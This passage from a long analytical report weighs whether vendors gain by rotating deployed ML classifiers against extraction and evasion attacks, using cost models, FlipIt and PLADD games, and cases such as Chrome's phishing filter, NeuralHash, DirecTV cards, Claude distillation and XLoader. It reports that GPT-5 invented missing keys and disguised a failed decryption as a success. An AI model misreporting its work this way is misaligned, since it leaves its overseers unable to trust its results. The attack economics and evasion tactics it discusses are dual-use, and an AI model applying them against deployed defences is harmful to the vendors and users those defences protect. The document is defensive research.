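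The number of extractions matters more when each one costs money. A phisher might get a new variant by reinstalling the browser, so a script could collect dozens overnight. If the vendor builds the variants into $50 security cameras, collecting all ten would cost about $1,450, and collecting 100 would cost about $26,000.

Few attackers would need every variant of the model. In Ding and colleagues' tests, three-quarters of the attacks built on seven variants also worked on an eighth variant, and an attacker could buy seven cameras for only $350. Variants protect users best when attackers find it hard to get more than one or two, for example because the device is expensive or the seller checks who is buying.

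fMTD takes this approach to its limit, with different models in every car. A million cars with 20 forks each would contain 20 million models that nobody at the manufacturer had examined. Each car would check only that a new fork was accurate enough on stored examples, and an average can hide new mistakes on particular signs. If a driver reported a misread sign, engineers would need that car's forks to reproduce the problem. The manufacturer could keep a record of the random numbers each car had used, but anyone who stole the record might be able to recreate the models in every car.

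## At what costs does rotation pay?

Rotation is worthwhile for a vendor if it costs less than leaving the old model in place and putting up with the attacks. That can be the case even if premise 4 is true and frequent rotation burdens the defender more than the attacker. A vendor that rotates fast enough to make attacks unprofitable must keep paying for new versions, even when attackers have given up and spend nothing.

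We can work out the costs at which rotation pays from R, X, L, T, V, H and c alone. The simple model below doesn't come from a published paper, though it overlaps with several published game-theoretic models.

### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose the vendor releases a new version every T days, and no old attack works on it. An attacker who takes on a version pays X, has a working attack after L days, and then earns V a day until the next release. The attacker's profit on that version is:

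V(T − L) − X

Attacking is worthwhile only if V(T − L) exceeds X. Setting the profit to zero gives the deterrence interval, the longest interval at which attacking each new version earns nothing:

T* = L + X/V

X/V is the number of days an attack must run to earn back its cost. If X is $2,000, V is $500 a day and L is 2 days, the attacker needs 2 days to build the attack and 4 more to break even, so T* is 6 days.

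This assumes that attackers weigh cost against gain, and some evidence suggests they do. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers put off developing new exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) because developing one has a large fixed cost.

Now suppose each version costs the vendor R = $30,000 and a working attack does H = $10,000 of harm a day. If the vendor never rotates, it loses H every day. If it rotates every T* days, it pays R/T* a day and suffers no harm. Rotating is therefore better when:

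R < H × T* = H(L + X/V)

The right-hand side is $60,000, so rotation pays. It costs $5,000 a day instead of $10,000, even though R is 15 times X.

At intervals longer than T*, the attacker goes after every version and has a working attack for T − L days out of every T. The vendor's daily loss is then:

R/T + H(T − L)/T = H + (R − HL)/T

HL, which is $20,000 here, is the harm each release prevents by making the attacker start again. If R exceeds HL, each release costs more than it saves, and the vendor is better off never rotating.

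| New version every | Cost of rotation per day | Harm per day | Total per day | Attacker's profit per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | −$1,500 if they tried |
| 6 days | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| 7 days | $4,286 | $7,143 | $11,429 | $500 |
| 10 days | $3,000 | $8,000 | $11,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 days | $1,000 | $9,333 | $10,333 | $12,000 |
| Never | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $500 a day |

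Monthly rotation may look like a sensible compromise, but it spends $1,000 a day to prevent $667 of harm.

The jump between six days and seven is a serious problem because no vendor knows X and V exactly. If attacking a version costs $1,400, T* is 4.8 days, and a vendor that rotates every six days loses about $11,700 a day. Rotating every four days costs $7,500 a day, 50% more than rotating every six days, but it still deters the attacker if X is as low as $1,000, half the vendor's estimate. AI agents are making extraction cheaper, so that margin could disappear quickly.

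If X and L fall far enough, rotation no longer pays at all. With X at $100 and L at six hours, T* is 0.45 days, or about 11 hours. Rotating that often would cost about $67,000 a day, so the vendor should accept the $10,000 a day of harm instead. Rotation would pay only if R were below $4,500.

### What the ratio of R to X leaves out

Dividing the condition for rotation by X shows how much more than the attacker a vendor can afford to spend per version:

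R/X < H/V + HL/X

In the main example, H/V is 20 and HL/X is 10, so rotation pays as long as a version costs the vendor less than 30 times what it costs the attacker.

If the harm H equals the attacker's gain V and the lag is close to zero, the condition becomes R < X. Premise 4 then follows from premise 3, and a defender who pays more per version than the attacker should not rotate. But H is often much larger than V. For example, if a phisher sells a password for $5 and the theft costs $500 to put right, H/V is 100.

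For the phishing filter, R is $13,930 in the ledger, and X is probably about $100. With a lag of six hours, deterring a phisher who earns $50 a day requires a new version every 2.25 days, which pays if the harm exceeds about $6,200 a day. For a phisher who earns $500 a day, the interval falls to 11 hours and the threshold rises to about $31,000 a day. Harm on that scale is possible for a browser with more than a billion users, but both intervals are shorter than the week-long staged release in the ledger.

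### When old attacks still work

An attacker whose old attack keeps a share c of its effect earns cV a day on the new version without doing anything. Building a new attack raises this to V, but only after L days, so the extra profit from the work is (1 − c)V(T − L) − X. The deterrence interval becomes:

T* = L + X/((1 − c)V)

Carry-over makes this interval longer, because an attacker with a partly working attack gains less from building another. But the old attack goes on doing cH of harm a day, which rotation doesn't prevent. The vendor's daily loss is R/T* + cH, and rotating beats doing nothing when:

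R < H((1 − c)L + X/V)

The table applies carry-over rates from the earlier tests to the main example: 39% for the retrained Magika, 66% for separately trained models (the lower of Hong and colleagues' results), and 99% to represent fine-tuning.

| Carry-over | T* | Rotation per day | Remaining harm per day | Total per day | Rotation pays if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 days | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
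| 39% | 8.6 days | $3,500 | $3,900 | $7,400 | $52,200 |
| 66% | 13.8 days | $2,200 | $6,600 | $8,800 | $46,800 |
| 99% | 402 days | $75 | $9,900 | $9,975 | $40,200 |

The limit on R falls slowly, but the benefit of rotating falls much faster. At 99% carry-over, the vendor still meets the condition but saves only $25 a day.

These figures assume that an old attack keeps the same share of its effect on every later version. If it instead keeps 39% of its effect on the next version and none after that, a new attack earns money on two versions. That makes it more attractive, and the vendor has to rotate every (L + X/V)/(1 + c) = 4.3 days to deter it. This costs about $7,000 a day, close to the $7,400 in the table, but the vendor has to release twice as often. Nobody has measured how quickly attacks on a real product lose their effect over several updates, so a vendor can't yet tell which schedule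 it needs.

### Attackers who share, and attackers who ignore the cost

One release disrupts every attacker's work. If ten attackers each earn $500 a day, together cause $100,000 of harm a day, and each pay the $2,000 separately, T* is still 6 days. The vendor pays the same $5,000 a day as with one attacker but prevents ten times as much harm.

If the ten share one extraction and the attacks built on it, they pay $2,000 once for a combined gain of $5,000 a day. They then break even in 0.4 days, so T* falls to 2.4 days and the vendor's bill rises to $12,500 a day. Rotation is still well worth it, since the harm would be $100,000. However many attackers join, T* can't fall below L, so the vendor never has to pay more than R/L, or $15,000 a day.

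Sharing helps attackers less when each one needs different attacks. If extraction accounts for $1,000 of the $2,000 and they can share only the extraction cost, each pays $1,100 and T* is 4.2 days.

Some attackers don't care what an attack costs, such as an intelligence agency that wants one particular image to get through or a hobbyist who enjoys the work. The vendor can't deter them with any rotation interval longer than L, so the X/V term drops out and rotation pays only if R is below HL. In the main example R is $30,000 and HL is $20,000, so a vendor facing only this kind of attacker shouldn't rotate the model.

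Rotation is more promising against a mixed group. Suppose nine of the ten attackers weigh their costs, one doesn't, and none of them share extractions or attacks. Releasing a new version every six days deters the nine. The tenth has a working attack for four days out of six and does about $6,700 of harm a day on average. Including the cost of rotation, the vendor loses about $11,700 a day, compared with $100,000 if it never rotates. But if the tenth attacker publishes each extraction and the finished attacks, the other nine pay almost nothing, and the vendor has to rotate every two days.

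### Who pays for the harm

So far the vendor has acted as if all the harm were its own. In practice, a phishing victim and the victim's bank usually bear most of the loss. If the vendor bears a share b of the harm, it has reason to rotate only when:

R < bH(L + X/V)

In the main example, b has to be more than half for rotation to pay for the vendor. A vendor that bears 20% of the loss loses $2,000 a day if it doesn't rotate and would pay $5,000 a day to rotate, so it does nothing. Its users lose the other $8,000 a day, which brings the total loss to twice the cost of rotation.

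A similar problem arises with patches, which fix flaws in software. *Security Patch Management: Share the Burden or Share the Damage?* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) studies how a vendor should release them. For the phishing filter, users could share the burden by paying at least $3,000 a day towards new versions, much less than the $8,000 they lose. Alternatively, a law could make the vendor share the damage by bearing at least half of it. The share needed rises with R, and a vendor with an R of $55,000 would have to bear more than 90%.

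Users rarely know how much of the harm a new model prevents, so a vendor may also be tempted to rotate for show. A monthly "security refresh" sounds reassuring, but here it would do more harm than good.

### Deterrence depends on keeping the schedule

The vendor gets the full benefit of rotating at T* only if attackers believe that the next version will arrive on time. Once the attackers have left, the vendor still pays $5,000 a day but sees no attacks, so someone will suggest stopping, and the attackers will return if it does.

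*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2020) analyses this difficulty in the published game closest to the simple model. A defender protects several machines, or nodes. Attacking a node costs the attacker C_A and takes time α to succeed. The attacker then earns r per unit of time until the defender recovers the node at a cost of C_D. The attacker sees every recovery, but the defender never sees the attacks. When attack times are fixed, the attacker gains nothing if the defender recovers the node every α + C_A/r units of time, which is L + X/V in the notation used here.

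Zhang and colleagues compare two versions of the game. In the first, each side chooses its strategy without knowing the other's, and a node is not worth protecting if C_D exceeds rα, which corresponds to R exceeding HL. In the second, the defender announces a schedule first and keeps to it, which can deter the attacker. A credible schedule raises the limit on R by HX/V. In the main example, the limit rises from $20,000 to $60,000. R is $30,000, so rotation pays only if the defender commits to a schedule.

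A vendor could make its schedule credible by publishing it, writing it into contracts with customers, or automating releases so that nobody has to approve the spending each week.

Their game uses the same r for the attacker's gain and the defender's loss, so it leaves out the H/V ratio that makes rotation worthwhile in many of these examples. It adds a limit on how often each side can act. A vendor with twenty on-device models and one validation team also faces such a limit, and may be unable to rotate all the models even when rotating each would be worthwhile.

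### FlipIt: taking turns without seeing the other player

FlipIt is the best-known game of repeated takeover. van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, designed it with thefts of passwords and cryptographic keys in mind. Two players compete for one resource. Either can take it at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and keeps it until the other moves. Neither can see who holds the resource without paying to move. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving:

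benefit = share of time in control − k × moves per day

The cost k is measured in days of control. It equals a side's dollar cost per version divided by the dollar value of a day of control to that side. In the main example, the defender's cost k₀ is R/H = 3 days and the attacker's cost k₁ is X/V = 4 days. The defender pays 15 times as many dollars per version as the attacker, but its cost in days is lower because a day of control is worth 20 times as much to it.

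When both players move at regular intervals with a random starting time, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of schedules that neither player can improve on alone. If k₀ is below k₁, the rates are:

- defender: 1/(2k₁) moves per day
- attacker: k₀/(2k₁²) moves per day

In the example, the defender moves every 8 days and the attacker every 10.7. The attacker holds the resource 37.5% of the time but spends as much as that is worth, so its benefit is zero, as it always is for the player with the higher cost in this equilibrium. The defender's benefit is 1 − k₀/k₁ = 0.25, so it loses $7,500 a day instead of $10,000.

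If X falls to $100, k₁ drops to 0.2 days and the roles reverse. The defender now moves once every 90 days and holds the resource about 3% of the time, which just covers its costs. Cheap re-extraction therefore hurts the defender in both FlipIt and the simple model, although in FlipIt the defender still moves occasionally.

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) still uses the periodic game and describes its outcome through the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, which is 4/3 in the main example. It adds an insider who may steal or leak part of the resource. For a model vendor, an employee who leaks each version two days early would eliminate the attack lag and cut T* from 6 days to 4.

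#### An attacker who sees the last move

van Dijk and colleagues also consider an attacker who learns, on each move, exactly when the defender last moved. Against a regular schedule this attacker soon works out when the next move is due and takes the resource back immediately afterwards. The defender then loses control almost all the time, unless it moves so often that no attack can pay for itself. That means moving more than once every k₁ days, or every 4 days in the example.

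The defender can also make its moves unpredictable. In what van Dijk and colleagues call exponential play, the chance of a move in the next hour is the same however long ago the last one was, so knowing the last move doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Whether the defender should then drive the attacker out depends on a threshold:

k₀ < 0.854 × k₁

When k₀/k₁ is below the threshold, the defender does best to move once every k₁ days on average, and the attacker's best response is then to stop playing. Above the threshold, driving the attacker out costs more than it's worth, so the defender should move less often and accept some loss of control. In the example, k₀/k₁ is 0.75, so the defender should drive the attacker out, at a cost of $7,500 a day. The threshold corresponds to an R of about $34,000.

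Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues use these results in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* to recommend randomising the time between password resets. Many organisations instead force a reset every 90 days.

Random timing is probably a bad choice for an on-device model. In FlipIt, even the better-informed attacker has to spend resources on a move to find out what has happened, whereas a phone's owner can check for a new version for free and start extracting it as soon as it arrives. Suppose the vendor switches from a regular six-day schedule to intervals of either 1 day or 11 days, with equal chances. The average is still 6 days, but the attacker earns nothing from the short interval and nine days of income from the long one, an average of 4.5 days per version. That income is worth $2,250 against a cost of $2,000, so attacking becomes profitable, while the regular schedule would have deterred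 it. An unpredictable schedule makes more sense for a model on a server, where attackers may not notice the change.

### PLADD: attackers who learn

Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed PLADD (Probabilistic Learning Attacker, Dynamic Defender), a version of the game FlipIt. *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD* (Jones, Outkin and colleagues, 2015) makes three changes to FlipIt that bring it closer to model extraction.

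An attack takes a random amount of time to succeed. The attacker learns from the first success, so later attacks tend to be faster. The defender can recover the resource in two ways. A *take* leaves the attacker's knowledge intact and doesn't interrupt an attack in progress. A *morph* cancels any attack in progress and returns the attacker to a beginner's slower speed.

If the defender has only takes and the attacker's chance of success is the same in every hour, setting the attacker's average gain to zero gives the deterrence interval τ:

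τ = (α + (1 + β)/λ) × (1 − e^(−λτ))

Here α is the fixed cost of an attack, β is its cost per day of work, and 1/λ is the average time to success. With the values from the main example (α = 4 days, β = 0 and 1/λ = 2 days), the interval is about 5.6 days, compared with 6 in the simple model, so making the lag random changes little in this case.

Jones and colleagues proved that a defender with regular takes can always move fast enough to drive out a rational attacker. To find out what moving-target defence adds, they compared the lowest cost of doing this with takes alone and with morphs also available. The two costs were equal or nearly equal over a large part of the range they examined. Morphs added value when they cost little more than takes and when they slowed the attacker down a lot. Cheaper attacks shrank the range in which morphs were worthwhile.

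For a phishing filter, a routine retrain is roughly a take in PLADD, because the phisher keeps the extraction script and the conversion code. Changing the protection, the kind of model or the features it uses is closer to a morph. Unlike a take, though, a retrain usually spoils part of any attack the phisher is still building.

A morph makes what an attacker learned about the old protection useless, so its value is limited to the time and money that knowledge would have saved. AI agents may be reducing that saving. If an agent can work out an unfamiliar protection in an hour for $20, a morph achieves very little.

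#### Why the switch is abrupt

Jones and colleagues also found that the defender's best strategy often jumps from never using morphs to using them as often as possible, with hardly any mixture in between. The change was more gradual when attacks cost much less than the defender's moves.

The simple model suggests why a jump can happen. A deterred attacker does no harm, so the vendor should choose the kind of update with the lowest cost per day, R/T*. The routine retrain costs $5,000 a day. Suppose a larger update, which also changes the protection, raises X to $3,000 and L to 4 days every time, so that T* is 10 days. At $50,000, the larger update would also cost $5,000 a day. The vendor should use only the larger update if it costs less than that, and never use it if it costs more.

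A version that costs more to produce can therefore make the defence cheaper overall. Li and Zheng (2019) argue in *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* that a defender should decide jointly which configuration to switch to and when, because the switching cost and the time an attack takes both depend on the configuration. A vendor that fixes a weekly schedule and then looks for the cheapest update to fit it may choose the wrong schedule and the wrong update.

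Rotation may also recover some of R by keeping the filter up to date. In *Adaptive Learning Theory*, Vineyard, Parekh and colleagues (2016) consider PLADD alongside the question of when to retrain a machine-learning model as the world changes. If each new version of the filter also prevents $10,000 of harm by recognising new kinds of phishing page, the vendor can subtract that from R, leaving $20,000. Slow rotation would then break even instead of losing money. This saving shrinks as releases become more frequent, because less has changed since the last one.

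### Where a deployed classifier departs from the games

The defender has to move faster in some games than in others, mainly because the games differ in what the attacker sees and how long an attack takes.

| Game | What the attacker sees | How long an attack takes | Interval needed in the main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipIt, regular moves on both sides | Nothing about the timing of moves | No time | 8 days |
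| FlipIt, better-informed attacker | The defender's last move, after paying to move | No time | 4 days |
| Simple model, and Zhang and colleagues | Every release | 2 days | 6 days |
| PLADD with takes only | Each loss of control | 2 days on average | 5.6 days |

The last two rows fit an on-device attacker best, because that attacker sees every release and needs some time to respond. All four rows leave out factors that matter for a real product.

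In FlipIt and PLADD, a player has either full control or none. But a phisher who evades Chrome's filter gets only their own pages through, and the filter still catches other phishers' pages, so H is only the extra harm from that one phisher's pages.

In these games, a defender's move also takes effect everywhere at once. If a release is instead staged over a week, an attacker in the first group to receive it can finish a two-day attack before most users get the new version, so L is effectively zero for those users. For customers who stay two releases behind, c is 100%.

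The attacker's income may not arrive evenly either. van Dijk and colleagues designed FlipIt for attackers who want lasting control rather than a single mission. Someone who needs to get one malicious file into one company collects the whole reward as soon as the attack works. If that reward is $50,000 and the attack costs $2,000, a six-day schedule won't deter them. To stop them, the defender would have to release a new version every L days or more often, which costs $15,000 a day in the main example.

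The simple model keeps costs fixed, and the attacker in PLADD learns only once between morphs. Real attackers keep every old version, and attacks built on several versions transfer better to new versions than attacks built on one. If X halves every few months as AI agents improve, the vendor has to rotate more and more often. In the main example, halving X cuts T* from 6 days to 4, and halving it again cuts T* to 3. At that point rotation costs $10,000 a day and no longer saves anything.

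A deterred attacker may pick another target. A phisher who gives up on Chrome can work on a different browser, so some of the harm that Google prevents may shift to that browser's users. The vendor still gains, but a regulator deciding whether to require rotation should count only the overall reduction in harm.

Jones and colleagues did not calibrate PLADD to a real system, and conclude that a practical analysis would need a model fitted to real scenarios and data. Nobody has published X, V and H for the same on-device classifier. A vendor can estimate R from its own accounts and measure L by paying a team to attack each release, but V is known mainly to the attackers.

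## What happened when products were re-issued and broken again?

Without those figures, the next best evidence comes from products that defenders re-issued and attackers broke again. Only two of the cases below involve neural networks on users' devices. The others involve things that are often easier to change, such as keys and scripts, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to models.

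### Two models that came out again

Researchers at Renmin University of China published attacks on Chrome's phishing filter in 2016 and 2023. Google kept releasing new versions between the two, and nobody was publicly trying to keep up with them, so the seven-year gap doesn't show how long the second break took.

For the first break, Liang and colleagues needed only about 26 hours of computer time to decode the filter's hashed features. They then got all 100 of the real phishing pages they tried past the latest version of Chrome. When they added page-structure features, each page needed only 2.2 of them on average. The same technique still worked on the text-based model in 2023, and Miao and colleagues needed a new attack only for the image classifier. Years of routine retraining therefore seem to have made little extra work for an attacker, while adding a different kind of model required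 new research.

Miao and colleagues also tried a change that needed no retraining. They blurred each screenshot slightly before the model scored it, and the filter then caught 92 of their 135 evasive pages. Carry-over was therefore about 32%, lower than for some of the full retrains described earlier. But they had not designed the pages to withstand blurring, and an attacker who extracted the new version could do so.

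Both attacks came from academics, and it is unclear whether Google added the image classifier because of the first one.

Apple's NeuralHash is a neural network that reduces a picture to a 96-bit fingerprint, called a hash, and is meant to give near-identical pictures the same hash. In 2021, Apple planned to run it on iPhones and compare the hashes of people's photos with those of known child sexual abuse images. That August, a developer named Asuhariet Yvgar published a working copy of the network taken from iOS 14.3, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Within hours, 9to5Mac reported, researchers had produced a collision, meaning two completely different images with the same hash.

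Apple replied that the published model was a generic version, not the one it would use. It also said that a second, secret algorithm on its servers would check any account with more than 30 matches, and that people would review the results. The cryptographer Matthew Green told reporters that Apple might "re-spin the hash function" before launch, but he expected collisions in the final system too.

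If Apple had changed NeuralHash, the organisations that supplied the hashes would have had to recompute one for every image in their databases. Apple had also promised that outside researchers could inspect the algorithm, and each new version would have made their earlier inspections out of date. The security blog Educated Guesswork noted that the main defence it could identify against evasion, keeping NeuralHash secret, would undermine the same promise.

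Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022 but left NeuralHash on its devices. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report discovering that Apple replaced the model on Macs around the end of 2023, without explanation. They had already extracted the earlier model from an iPhone running iOS 16.2 and converted it with a publicly available tool, so they did not have to repeat Yvgar's investigation. The new model stores its numbers at lower precision. When they wrote the paper, at least a year and a half after the new model's release, nobody had publicly reverse-engineered it.

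That is a very long attack lag, but it is weak evidence that rotation works. Apple has not disclosed what NeuralHash is now for, so an attacker gains nothing by fooling it. V is therefore close to zero, and even a small X is enough to deter attackers.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could still run the new model without understanding how it worked, and they used it to look for pairs of unaltered photos that showed different people but had the same hash. With an ideal 96-bit hash, the first such pair should appear after about 281 trillion images. The old model had produced several after about 65,000 faces. In the new model, collisions were rarer among sharp pictures of faces but more common among blurred ones, so the update did not remove the weakness. They didn't report whether the same pairs collided in both models, so their results don't measure carry-over. Apple reproduced their findings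 and told them it was investigating solutions.

Microsoft has left PhotoDNA, an older image-matching system, in place even though it is broken. More than 150 organisations use it, and leaked code has long allowed anyone to compute its hashes. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published the first mathematical description of a function that gives the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. PhotoDNA uses conventional image processing, so Microsoft could change it without retraining anything. But all those organisations would probably have to rebuild their databases, which may cost far more than writing a new function.

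No vendor is publicly known to have replaced an on-device classifier because somebody extracted it. The nearest case is Google's protected version of Magika, a model that identifies file types. That version runs on Gmail's servers, where attackers can't read it.

### Disc keys: broken before the release date

The film industry has much more experience of re-issuing products that attackers have copied. HD DVD and Blu-ray discs used an encryption system called AACS, and every player contained secret keys to unlock them. If somebody extracted and published a player's keys, the studios could make new discs that those keys could not unlock.

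The first player keys appeared on the internet in February 2007. The studios' first discs to block them were due in shops on 22 May, three months later, partly because player manufacturers had a right to 90 days' notice. Five days before the release, the company SlySoft updated its copying software to handle the new discs. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had apparently extracted keys from another player earlier and kept them secret until the studios had blocked all the others.

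The blocking also made work for people outside the studios. Corel, a maker of playback software, told its users to install a free patch or lose the ability to play high-definition discs, according to a report on the Fox News website (2015). In the same report, a representative of the AACS group said the group fully expected more attacks and could fix them the same way.

Princeton CITP's *AACS*, from the same series of blog posts, worked out how much the studios could expect to save. Suppose attackers take an average of C days to break into another player, and a disc earns most of its money over D days. (The post calls the second quantity L, which here means attack lag.) If both sides play as well as they can, the share of the value of protection that the studios keep is roughly:

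C/(C + D)

The post's guess is that C would be a matter of weeks and D a matter of months. If C is three weeks and D is thirteen, the studios would keep about 19%. The model also assumes that the studios can block a player as soon as attackers use its keys, and with a 90-day delay they would keep less.

In this model, the attackers' best strategy is to wait until enough new discs have come out before using a newly broken player. SlySoft did something similar. Its attack lag was negative, which the cost model in the previous section does not account for.

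A phisher can't prepare quite as SlySoft did, because SlySoft's second set of keys was already inside players that people owned, while next month's phishing-detection model isn't on anybody's phone until Google ships it. But a phisher who knows two ways to fool the filter can hold one back. The vendor will collect examples of the method in use and train the next version on them, and the phisher can switch to the other on release day. The results of Miao and colleagues' retraining trial would look less encouraging against a phisher who did this.

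The studios had a harder job than a classifier vendor in another respect. New keys protected only new discs, so discs already released stayed copyable, whereas a software update can replace a classifier on devices already in use. But a new key is just a random number, so the studios never had to test its accuracy against the old one, as a vendor must with a retrained classifier.

### Pay-TV cards: cheap strikes and expensive swaps

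DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster, gave each customer a smart card that controlled which channels the receiver could unscramble. Pirates altered these cards to unlock every channel. The company could respond in two ways, one far more expensive than the other.

DirecTV's cheap option was to disable altered cards with a signal sent through the satellite feed. US customs agents had sold more than 3,500 pirate cards in an undercover operation, and the Department of Justice reports that DirecTV disabled all of them in July 1999. The company's most famous use of the signal came on 21 January 2001, after four years of fighting over one type of card. The Register (2001) estimated that thousands of these hacked cards were in circulation in the United States, while the Los Angeles Business Journal put the number disabled that day in the hundreds of thousands.

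The Business Journal also quotes a description of the strike as "a short-term solution". Pirates could send their cards back to the seller for reprogramming or buy gadgets that undid the damage, but customers had to pay for each repair. A pirate card sold for about $325 to $425. If one saved its owner $75 a month (an assumed figure), a $375 card would take five months to pay for itself. A strike every few months could therefore make piracy a poor bargain for viewers even if pirates defeated every one, as long as repairs were expensive enough.

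The costly way was to replace every customer's card. According to records from the US District Court for the District of Kansas, DirecTV issued its "H" cards until October 2002 and the next type until April 2004. When it began sending out its fourth generation since 1994, it planned to distribute more than 15 million cards over six months, according to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*. Next TV's *Pegasus Helps Catch DBS Pirate* reports that DirecTV's president had earlier admitted such a mailing would be a considerable cost, but he gave no figure. At an assumed $10 a card, 15 million cards would cost $150 million. The old cards had to keep working until customers received new ones, so pirates had months of service left after the swap began.

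The later cards seem to have held up, and the pirates fell too far behind to recover. If so, DirecTV won with a card that was much harder to break, after years of frequent small changes had failed to end the piracy. *Attacks on Pay-TV*, which draws lessons from earlier piracy, warns that pirates will reverse-engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a chance of making a million dollars. DirecTV's later cards look like an exception, though pirates may have moved on to easier targets.

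The same lessons advise designers to plan for recovery from the start, and include a clever way to avoid replacing every card. The broadcaster makes a grid of keys with six rows of five, and each card holds one key from every row. Suppose pirates break two cards. They then know at most two of the five keys in any row, and the broadcaster can send its next update using the keys that they don't know. An honest customer's card becomes useless only if all six of its keys are among the known ones. If the broadcaster handed out the keys at random, the chance of that is:

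(2/5)^6 ≈ 0.4%

With 10 million customers, the broadcaster would have to replace about 41,000 cards instead of all 10 million.

A classifier vendor can't target its response like this. Breaking one card reveals six of the 30 keys, but extracting the model from one phone reveals the decision function on every phone that runs it. The closest equivalent is to give customers different models, but these are less independent than different keys because attacks on one model carry over to others.

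### Scripts: changing something that has to run anyway

Websites can change more often than discs or cards. Google frequently alters the script that YouTube's video player relies on, and some of the changes break tools for downloading videos. Volunteers maintain the best-known tool, a free program called yt-dlp, and usually publish a fix within days of a break. Because one fix serves every user, attackers are sharing a single extraction, which shortens the deterrence interval.

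For years, yt-dlp interpreted the relevant parts of the script with its own simplified code, which failed when Google wrote something unfamiliar. In late 2025 the volunteers began requiring a full JavaScript engine, the kind of program that runs scripts in a browser. The tool can now run much more of what Google sends without anyone having to understand it first. Users have to install the engine, but only once.

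A phisher who copies a model from memory has the same advantage. Google still has reasons to keep changing the script. Each break is a nuisance for people who download videos, and a computer can quickly test whether videos still play, whereas a retrained classifier needs far more checking.

### An attacker who welcomes the new version

The attackers discussed so far would have preferred the product to stay the same, but those who use distillation (training one model on another's answers) would prefer it to change. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

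Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax's extraction campaign was still running. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. This is Anthropic's own account, and it competes with MiniMax, but it could see the traffic directly, so the timing is probably reliable.

MiniMax took 24 hours to start collecting from the new model, and finishing the collection would have taken much longer. The quick start still suggests that an attacker who already has accounts, prompts and software can point them at a new version with little delay. If the model ran on the attacker's own phone, the attacker wouldn't need to set up accounts.

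The comparison doesn't help to judge whether rotation works as a defence against evasion, because MiniMax wanted Claude's abilities. As with other kinds of model theft, a new release only gave it more to copy.

Anthropic did ban accounts, but the companies reached Claude through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. These resellers ran large networks of fake accounts, one with more than 20,000 at once. In this case the attacker did the replacing, and a fake account is presumably much cheaper to create than to detect.

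### XLoader: the malware authors as defenders

XLoader is a malicious program that steals information from infected computers. The criminals behind it keep re-issuing it to hide the addresses of the servers that control it. Security analysts take each new version apart to find those addresses, which help them detect infections and track the criminals' campaigns.

For a long time this worked well for the criminals. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025), a report from the security company Check Point, describes how they changed the encryption and packaging so often that automated tools for extracting the addresses stopped working almost as soon as analysts had written them. Version 5 added a built-in layer of packaging, and versions 6 and 7 added dozens of functions that decrypt one another in a chain. The real addresses are hidden among dozens of decoys. The next version might already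 be out by the time analysts had finished with the current one.

L was often longer than T. The analysts' results also went out of date, much as attack inputs do, because a list of last month's addresses may be no use against this month's campaign. So XLoader is a real case of frequent re-issue wearing down the analysts, contrary to the argument against rotation.

Bukhteyev then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to analyse version 8.0. In under nine minutes, it produced a first report that identified an encryption method, concluded that the program was packed and suggested that it might be XLoader. Work that used to take days, such as writing the decryption scripts, took hours. Bukhteyev still had to supervise, because the model sometimes invented missing keys and once re-encoded the output of a failed decryption to make it look right. Bukhteyev therefore required evidence from the program's code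 for every specific claim, and confirmed some results by running the malware under a debugger.

This is a security company's account of one sample, and XLoader's developers have had time to respond. But stronger models have come out since GPT-5, and the benchmark results described earlier suggest the work has become even cheaper. If analysis takes hours, the developers would have to release a new version every day or so to stay ahead.

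Malware authors can at least try frequent replacement, because they only have to make sure that a new version still runs and still steals information. An occasional failure on somebody's computer does them little harm, whereas Google can't accept such failures for Chrome's users. XLoader also gains more from each change than a retrained classifier does, because its developers redesign the protection. DirecTV did the same with its later cards. New AACS keys didn't change the system's design, and neither does retraining a model that the vendor still loads in the same way.

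### Whose costs are on record

No public case records what both sides spent on a rotated classifier. The table shows how little is known even about the better-documented contests.

| Contest | Defender's cost per change | Attacker's cost per break | Time from change to next break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's phishing filter | Unknown | Computing only: about 26 hours in 2016, 10.7 minutes a page in 2023 | Unknown |
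| NeuralHash | Unknown | Unknown | No public extraction after at least 18 months |
| AACS keys | Three months' delay, no dollar figure | Unknown | Five days before release |
| DirecTV cards | Over 15 million cards in one swap, no dollar figure | Unknown; viewers paid $325–425 a card | Later cards apparently held |
| YouTube's script | Unknown | Volunteers' time | Usually days |
| XLoader | Unknown | Days of an analyst's time, later hours | Days, later hours |

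The most relevant cells are the hardest to fill. Companies rarely publish what a release costs them, and criminals have even less reason to publish their costs. Academics report some of theirs, but they usually stop after breaking one version because a second break of the same product is hard to publish.

A research group could fairly easily collect the attacker's half of such a record for Chrome by saving each version of the phishing model as it arrives, testing the old evasive pages on it, and timing how long it takes to make new ones. Only Google could supply the defender's half.
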